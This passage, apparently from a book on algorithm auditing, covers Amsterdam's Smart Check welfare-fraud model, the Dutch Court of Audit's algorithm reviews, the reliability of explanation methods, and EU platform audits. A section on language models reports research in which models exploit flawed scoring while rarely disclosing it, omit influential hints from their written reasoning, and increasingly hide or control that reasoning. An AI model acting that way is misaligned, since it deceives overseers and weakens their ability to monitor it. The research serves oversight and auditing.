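| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. Among people with nothing to investigate, it flagged non-Dutch applicants 70% more often. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant. An auditor could have accurately reported bias against either group, depending on the criterion.

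The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 50 people with a Western nationality, 20 of whom were worth investigating, and 50 with a non-Western nationality, 30 of whom were. A model will tend to give higher scores to people with features common in the second group, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

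Reweighting removes this association. If each of the 20 Western cases worth investigating counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 non-Western ones counts as about 0.83, both groups contribute 25. Cases not worth investigating get the opposite weights, about 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. The model then learns from data in which half of each group counts as worth investigating. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

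The correction worked on the test data. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city didn't try to correct other disparities, and some grew. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already harder on full-time parents than on other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap, which the city had never tested for. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags also grew.

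When groups differ in how often they warrant investigation, they can't be equal on every measure of bias at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another for such groups. On the city's test data, a perfect model would have wrongly flagged no one, and it would have flagged about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants, a smaller difference than the first model's.

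### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, about as before | Women, by 22% |

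Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that should have been flagged.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results differently. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is easier to check because they published the aggregate counts behind it.

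The disagreement may come partly from the lack of a good comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Lighthouse's account fits better with the city's register entry, which says that staff checked applications after the model had labelled them. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison with caseworkers relied on different applicants from an earlier period.

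The journalists' figures also have weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The conclusions stayed the same. Still, an auditor who had asked the city to repeat the bias test before the pilot might have found that the city couldn't reproduce it exactly.

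### Why the correction did not last

The applicants in the pilot were probably very different from the people in the training data. More than half of the past investigations in those data were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that warrant investigation and 25% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications warrant investigation, it makes 350 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 49 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold.

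But this change doesn't easily explain why the bias reversed. The first model's results imply that about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants in the test data had nothing to investigate. If reweighting brought the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged to 14% in both groups, the model still flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 26% of the Dutch ones. Among live applicants, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong, those rates would have put non-Dutch people at a disadvantage. The pilot showed the opposite, so something else probably changed, such as the circumstances of the people applying.

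Chance may also have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. The 95% interval for the women's rate relative to the men's, calculated with the formula used earlier for New York's impact ratios, runs from 0.93 to 1.62. That range includes 1, so the result is compatible with no bias. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 of the same men and 293 of the same women, the interval would run from 1.06 to 1.40, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The pilot could show very little about smaller groups, such as women with a migration background who have children.

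The outcomes were uncertain because the city learned them mainly for people it investigated. Its fairness measure has the advantage of requiring outcomes only for the people the model flagged, but it depends on investigators treating everyone alike. Suppose the model flags 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of each have made an error. If investigators search the women's files more thoroughly and find 36 errors there but 20 among the men, the records will show 64 wrong flags for women and 80 for men. The city would conclude that the model was unfair to men, and a new model trained on these records would learn to flag women more often.

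The city could have estimated how many errors the model missed by investigating a random sample of the people it hadn't flagged. But that would have meant investigating people nobody suspected, and the project was supposed to reduce such investigations.

### Failed assurance or a successful test

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The official reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which is weaker than saying the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He had described the project as an experiment to see whether the model would work, and by that standard the pilot served its purpose.

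Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no amount of testing could have justified the project. He told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that the city had used every tool the responsible-AI field recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could disadvantage women with a migration background. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected that the council had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and asked what else the city could have done with the money, roughly €500,000 plus Deloitte's fee.

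The pilot worked as a test because the city had decided in advance to judge the model on bias and performance, and stopped when the results were poor. The city failed in how it turned development results into public claims. Before the pilot, it wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. Those statements described tests on old applications, but a resident would reasonably have read them as describing the system in use. Both were still in the entry when it last changed, in September 2025, although the model's status was "out of use".

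The city could also have learned much of this at less risk to applicants. Its 2022 test had no consequences for anyone, and the city could have run the corrected model the same way on new applications before letting it trigger investigations. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. That is a good reason to test on current applicants, but the first such test doesn't have to affect their benefits.

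Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, reasonably objected that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The framework that Amsterdam relied on came from the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national government's auditor. The Court developed it in 2021 with many government bodies because the government had no common set of basic requirements. The Court then examined nine algorithms and published the results in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

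The Court chose algorithms that had a large impact on citizens or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the results don't represent the whole government. It excluded pilots. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply legal rules to benefit applications. The other two were a photo-checking system and a police model that forecasts crime.

The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical principles in all four. The Court summarised its findings under 12 important elements, including monitoring, bias in the model, bias in the data, and control over who can change the system. To pass, an organisation had to have taken measures against the risks on every element that applied, and it failed if a high risk remained on any of them.

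The Court gained access to the models and could explain in broad terms how they worked. It put the burden of proof on organisations to show that their controls were effective, as in the 59-item test of a control. General IT policies were often not enough, because the Court wanted protection specific to the algorithm. Organisations that had hired a supplier could not show that the supplier's controls worked, and the Court counted this against them.

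Only three of the nine algorithms met the requirements: one that matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, one that assesses medical fitness to drive, and one that sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. Three others failed mainly on IT management. The remaining three, at the police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data, failed in several areas.

Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only authorised employees could access or change the algorithm. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) had found that the algorithms were not black boxes. However, the identity office's photo checker had become one because the contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office could not tell whether the system still worked properly, or whether it rejected passport photos from some groups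 more often.

The Court also found that organisations often took a lack of error messages as proof that an algorithm was working. Meta's silent sampling alarm shows that this is unreliable evidence.

A pass was better evidence about controls than about outcomes. For traffic fines, the Court found a written service-quality agreement with the vehicle authority, which supplies the data, and regular monitoring of availability, performance and disruptions. These are sensible controls, but a count of fines sent to the wrong person would be more direct evidence that they work. Most of the nine organisations did not check for bias. The three that passed used no variables such as nationality, which is reassuring for a simple matching system. It would be less reassuring for a model that learns from past investigations, since Smart Check also left out nationality. Smart Check might well have passed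 before its pilot, because it had bias tests and impact assessments.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to address the shortcomings. She asked ministries to have their information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime, and was satisfied with their answers. Because those officers work for the ministries, their judgement is weaker evidence than the Court's. Several organisations rejected some of the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

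The Court said it would follow up on its recommendations, and it has continued to audit algorithms. By February 2025 it was examining three a year, according to the Dutch Interior Ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). When the Court surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems in current or past use (DataGuidance, *Netherlands*, 2024). At three a year, examining them all would take more than 140 years, so the choice of systems matters. The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has since returned to the police, and its report on the Justice Ministry's 2025 accounts includes a section on an algorithm called iTrechter.

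## Experiments on explanations as audit evidence

Amsterdam's staff could see how much each fact added to a Smart Check score because the city had chosen an interpretable model. For more complex models, organisations use an explanation method, a separate procedure that identifies which inputs led to a given output. Many governance policies list such explanations as a control. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, recommends two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, for examining opaque models.

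An auditor can easily confirm that an explanation method ran and that somebody stored the results, but it is much harder to confirm that the results are right. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. They have proposed many measures of faithfulness, but in experiments these often disagree, and some fail to detect explanations that are plainly wrong.

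### Shapley values, surrogate models and counterfactuals

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a good income or a good postcode, and an applicant has both. One way to test whether the postcode mattered is to replace it with a bad one and rerun the model. The model still approves the applicant because of their income, so by this test the postcode's importance is 0.

SHAP can give a different answer. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the gains from a joint project among the participants. Here the participants are the model's *n* input features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a reference applicant. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

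φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes *i*. The term *v*(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The sum equals the average change in output when feature *i* switches from the reference value to the applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time.

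For the lender, an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the reference applicant has a bad income and a bad postcode. The postcode adds 0 if the income switches first, because the model already approves, and 1 if the postcode switches first, so its average is 0.5. The income also gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the full difference of 1.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The 0 means that this applicant would have been approved whatever their postcode, while the 0.5 is the postcode's share of the credit for the approval. That share also depends on the reference. If the reference applicant has a good income, the postcode's Shapley value is 0. The value is 0.125 if the calculation averages over a population in which half have a good income and, independently, half have a good postcode.

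A regulator would probably want to know whether the lender uses postcodes at all. A direct test shows this more clearly than any of these numbers. If the auditor submits applications with bad incomes, the model approves every one with a good postcode and rejects all the others.

LIME fits a simple surrogate model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of the applicant. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets out, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

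L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the complex model, L measures how badly *g* imitates it, πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to the applicant *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. Typically the software makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The postcode's coefficient in the regression then measures its importance.

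The coefficient depends on how quickly the weights fall as the copies become less like the original. If all four combinations of good and bad income and postcode count equally, the postcode's coefficient is 0.5. If each altered feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the coefficient is 0.2. As the weight on altered copies approaches zero, so does the coefficient. The lender could therefore get almost any coefficient between 0 and 0.5 by changing a setting that an assurance report might not mention.

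A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The fictional lender in Compact tells a rejected applicant that they would have been approved with an extra €500 of monthly income or a mortgage €50,000 smaller. An auditor can check this explanation by rerunning the model with the new figures, and could apply the 59-item test to a random sample of such explanations.

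But a true counterfactual can be incomplete. The lender in the earlier example could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that a good income would have changed the decision, without ever mentioning postcodes.

### Choosing a criterion for credit refusals

US law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. The official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but prescribes no single method for choosing them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses credit-refusal notices to examine how an auditor could choose between conflicting measures of an explanation's faithfulness.

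One measure they compare, sufficiency, keeps only the features named in an explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks how much the output falls. Suppose an explanation of the lender's approval names only the postcode. The explanation gets the best possible score on sufficiency, because a good postcode alone secures approval, but the worst on comprehensiveness, because removing the postcode changes nothing.

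Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, can also give a conflicting ranking. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which claim about the model the explanation is meant to express.

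This is a practical problem for auditors because ISAE 3000 requires criteria that lead different practitioners to similar results. "The explanations are faithful" does not meet that requirement, but a more specific criterion could, such as "Each notice gives the two factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an applicant who only just qualified."

A criterion for choosing which reasons to give for refusing credit can be precise and still be poor. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, though neither does so alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

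The first two factors get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons omits them and lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work either. If two factors can each trigger a penalty on their own, and an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor then gets an importance of 0, like the postcode, and neither would appear in the notice.

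Shanklin and colleagues give good grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but its worked example used a considerably stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile for every factor. An auditor who only recalculated the Shapley values would find no error with either reference.

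### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

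The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. For the news texts, which averaged about 44 words, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants.

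Some of the high agreement scores mean little. The defendants' data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so two methods that chose five features at random would share about 71% of them on average. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were patches of the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

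Two explanations can differ without either being wrong, as the lender's 0 and 0.5 show, but people who see both need a good reason to prefer one. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting pairs to 25 participants from universities and companies. When KernelSHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for Gradient×Input, a gradient method. The most common reasons they gave were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and an explanation's match with their intuition (32%). Intuition is a particularly bad guide for an auditor, because an explanation that exposes a fault will often be surprising.

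The study's best-known finding is that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. The 86% is 12 of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, so the true percentage could be quite different. The other two suggested using a metric such as fidelity, also called faithfulness.

### Explanations of a randomised model

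In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to the model's output. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour should change substantially.

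The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. Again, the maps should have changed.

When the researchers randomised parts of the network, the maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

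The maps from two other methods were visually misleading. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, had dropped to about zero. An auditor who only looked at the maps might well have accepted them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. If an image contains one object, a map may highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. In the paper's experiments, which used images with several objects but only one that determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and neither is passing, since a method's explanations could change with the model and still be wrong every time.

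The lender's auditor could still use this idea by asking for a second model trained on shuffled repayment records and running the explanation method on both models. If the refusal notices gave the same reasons for both, they would be poor evidence of what the real model had learned. But the auditor would need the lender's cooperation, because query access to the real model isn't enough.

### Whether fidelity and stability scores track correctness

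A vendor could also give an auditor numerical scores for its explanations. Fidelity scores are meant to measure how well an explanation matches the model, and stability scores are meant to measure how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers need cases where they already know the correct explanation to test whether a high score means an explanation is correct.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four fidelity metrics using decision trees, which reach each prediction through a visible series of yes-or-no tests. They trained trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images and built explanations from the pixels each tree had tested. All four metrics should have given these explanations perfect scores, but none did, and the best was 30% off. The researchers concluded that the metrics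 weren't reliable enough for real use. That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because they had to choose how much weight to give each pixel, and the explanations might have lost points for those weights rather than for the pixels.

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024), the same researchers found that two stability measures failed to identify random explanations as wrong. High stability doesn't prove that explanations are correct, because a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

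Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried a different test of correctness. If an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its features, adding up the effects it assigns to them should reproduce the model's predictions on new data. On 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP's explanations reproduced about 80% of the variation in the predictions and LIME's about 54%. Scrambled versions of both did worse than always guessing the model's average output.

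They then checked whether established scores ranked four explanation methods in the same order as this test. In the table, 1 means a score always gave the same order as the test, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | What it measures | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Fidelity | 0.45 |
| Infidelity | Fidelity | 0.43 |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability | 0.04 |
| Sparseness | Concentration on a few features | 0.01 |
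| Complexity | Spread across features | 0.00 |

The fidelity scores contained some information about correctness, but the stability score contained almost none. In a separate test with deliberately damaged explanations, the infidelity metric failed on a scrambled explanation, and the sparseness and complexity metrics gave better scores to the damaged explanations than to the intact ones.

Selbæk and Hammer's own test adds up the effect of each feature separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "good income or good postcode" and is an incomplete measure of correctness. If the four combinations of income and postcode were equally common, even the best explanation of this kind would account for only two-thirds of the variation in the lender's decisions. SHAP also wasn't always the best method on the test, as it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots on artificial data with independent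 features. Partial dependence plots are an older method that shows how the average prediction changes with one feature.

Other studies from 2026 had similar results. *DocXEval* (2026) evaluated explanations of models that read documents and found that two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with the others. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three highly accurate models for reading chest X-rays. InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable under one explanation method, but DenseNet201's were the most stable under another. A hospital therefore can't meaningfully claim that a model's explanations are stable without naming the explanation method.

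*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is more honest than quoting the most flattering score, but it gives the auditor no rule for reaching a conclusion.

An auditor could learn more by testing an explanation method on a model whose behaviour is already known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides handcrafted neural networks for this purpose. The lender's auditor could similarly build a small model that relies on postcodes and check whether the lender's explanation method reveals this reliance. If it doesn't, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the method, though passing the test wouldn't guarantee that it works on the real model.

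Even a faithful explanation is easy to misread. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most of the methods they studied give importance to some features that have no relation to the outcome. Suppose customers' bank balances include a refundable deposit whose size has nothing to do with whether they repay loans. A good model would subtract the deposit to measure their savings better. An explanation that gives the deposit importance would be faithful, because the deposit affects the model's output, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that people with large deposits are riskier borrowers.

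### A single explanation from a remote service

Someone who applies for a loan online usually gets one decision and one explanation, and can't examine the model. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that such an applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the model used forbidden features such as sex or age.

The proof assumes that the provider may be dishonest and that recipients can check only whether the explanation fits their own details and the decision they received. Under these assumptions, a dishonest provider can give explanations that look reasonable but mislead. This holds even if every explanation has to be a general rule, such as "we refuse everyone with an income below €2,000", because one recipient can't see how the service treats everyone else.

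The proof doesn't apply to an auditor who can send many queries. If two applications differ only in forbidden features and get different decisions from the same fixed model, the model must be using those features. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many pairs an auditor would need to test to find such a case, using 30 neural networks trained on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. Changing employment, age, sex and personal status, and foreign status together altered 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and personal status altered 0.27%.

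They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of detecting the use of these features. The earlier formula for clean samples gives about 107 and 1,700. Either way, few customers could send that many applications, and a provider could block anyone who tried. An auditor with query access could easily run the test with a few thousand pairs, provided the service treated the auditor's queries like everyone else's.

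This test would miss a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one. If the lender used postcode instead of race, and the two were closely correlated, changing only an applicant's recorded race would never alter a decision. So the auditor would also have to compare approval rates across racial groups.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how complete this written reasoning is. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a complete account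 of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 model in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

These results make a mention of a factor much better evidence that it influenced an answer than an omission is that it didn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a postcode influenced a model's answer. If the model's reasoning mentions the postcode in 25% of the cases where it had an influence, and never otherwise, finding no mention lowers the probability only to about 43%. The 25% figure comes from tests of a 2025 model using planted hints, so it may be quite wrong for a current product. But an auditor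 can run the same kind of experiment on that product by changing the postcode and comparing the answers.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) offers a way to check metrics that automatically score written explanations. Researchers edit a model so that they know which fact it relies on, then count how often a metric scores the explanation that gives that fact higher than one that doesn't. An auditor could run this check on a metric before using it.

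A model may also reach its answer without writing out the important steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. It also found that these models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to.

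In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. If that continues, written reasoning will become weaker evidence with each new model, even if a company's controls stay the same. Auditors would have to measure how complete the written reasoning is for each new model. The institute nevertheless thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so auditors still have good reason to read it.

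### Explanations as leads for further tests

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if the auditor treats it as a lead rather than a finding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. A postcode importance of 0.5 would prompt the lender's auditor to change the postcodes on applications with bad incomes. The auditor would then report the rise in approvals from 0% to 100%, not the importance score, because the rise doesn't depend on which explanation method suggested the test.

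The auditor should test legally sensitive features whatever the explanations show, because a missing lead could leave serious discrimination undiscovered, while a false lead wastes only a few tests. If the model has 40 features, changing each of them on 500 applications takes 20,000 queries. That is usually feasible, so leads about single features don't save much work.

Leads are more valuable when the auditor is testing combinations of features. Forty features form 9,880 groups of three, and testing every group on 500 applications would take nearly five million queries. A disagreement between methods can help narrow the search. If the postcode's importance is 0 when the auditor removes it but its Shapley value is 0.5, another feature can probably take its place, and the auditor can look for that feature first.

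## European audits of large online platforms

The EU requires the largest online platforms to explain how their recommender systems choose what people see, and to pay an outside auditor to check every year that they have done so. The audit requirement comes from Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, and applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits also cover dozens of other obligations, such as handling complaints about moderation, protecting minors and reducing risks to society.

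The first 19 services published their reports in late 2024. Because the European Commission investigates the same companies under the same law, readers can sometimes compare an auditor's conclusion with the regulator's. In the first case it decided, the Commission found that X (formerly Twitter) had breached three obligations. X's auditor had judged it compliant with two of them.

### What auditors have to do

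The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. For each obligation, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that wouldn't change the conclusion. "Negative" means it didn't comply. A single negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

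The law sets a platform's obligations, but the platform can propose what counts as meeting them, which gives it considerable influence over the audit criteria. Before the audit starts, it must give the auditor a description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on these.

The rules distinguish analysing information from testing, which means measurements, experiments or other checks. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls. They must also test compliance with the obligation itself, including by testing algorithms, but only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. The European Commission goes further in the preamble, saying that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, such as reproducing accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment or collecting data from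 the live service. An auditor with no doubts could still satisfy the binding articles largely by analysing documents and logs.

The auditor must assess whether the platform's measures against risks to society are effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed each risk before and after it introduced them. This assessment is closer to a conclusion about outcomes than anything in a typical SOC 2 report.

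### Two audits of X's recommender explanations

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and let users switch between any available options. Two firms have audited X against these requirements and reached different conclusions.

X's *Independent Audit* (2024), by FTI Consulting, covered August 2023 to August 2024. FTI gave positive conclusions on whether X set out the parameters of its recommender systems and let users choose, but a negative conclusion on whether X explained the criteria and their importance. X described the systems on a separate page, which FTI found neither clear nor comprehensive enough. FTI told X to put the explanation in its terms and conditions and to give the relative importance of each parameter.

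The accounting firm BDO audited the next ten months and gave positive conclusions on all three requirements. Its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), gives the text of the law as the criterion for each requirement. X was responsible for interpreting that text and developing any further benchmarks. BDO asked X about each requirement and then inspected the evidence. It found that the terms linked to the documentation, confirmed that the documentation gave the most significant criteria and the reasons for their importance, and checked that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs.

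X may have improved its explanation between the audits, although BDO doesn't mention any change. The firms also seem to have expected different things, since FTI wanted the explanation in the terms themselves and BDO accepted a link.

BDO describes no test of whether the stated parameters determine what people see, so a clear but false explanation could pass. If a platform says that replies to a post count for more than likes, an auditor could change the number of replies to a sample of posts in a test environment and check whether the ranking changes as the explanation implies.

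The two firms also disagreed about the protection of minors. FTI gave a negative conclusion because X relied on the ages that users entered. BDO gave a positive conclusion after reading X's 2023 risk assessment and checking, among other things, that X automatically removed users under 13. If X still relied on self-declared ages, that check shows only that X removed children who gave their real age.

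### Conclusions across platforms

KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, compared the 23 reports from the second round with the 19 from the first in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). It reported that the share of negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments.

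These shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This makes the improvement look larger than it was. Three of FTI's negative conclusions on X concerned deceptive design, the assessment of risks to society and the measures against those risks. BDO reached no conclusion on any of the three, so they were no longer counted as negative, although nobody had found that X complied.

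The table gives KPMG's second-round figures for seven obligations. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Avoiding deceptive design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Explaining the criteria in recommender systems | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
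| Protecting minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assessing risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Giving researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors gave by far the most negative conclusions on the obligation to send timely notices, which they could check against records. They have no comparably simple way to check whether a platform has reduced "negative effects on civic discourse", one of the risks the law names. The low rate of negative conclusions on risk reduction is therefore weak evidence that the measures work.

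The overall opinions contain very little information. In the second round, 19 of 23 were negative. KPMG puts the first-round figure at 84%, or about 16 of 19, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18, including qualified opinions. The one-failure rule makes a high figure almost inevitable. If a platform had 75 obligations and an independent 3% chance of failing each one, it would get a negative opinion about 90% of the time.

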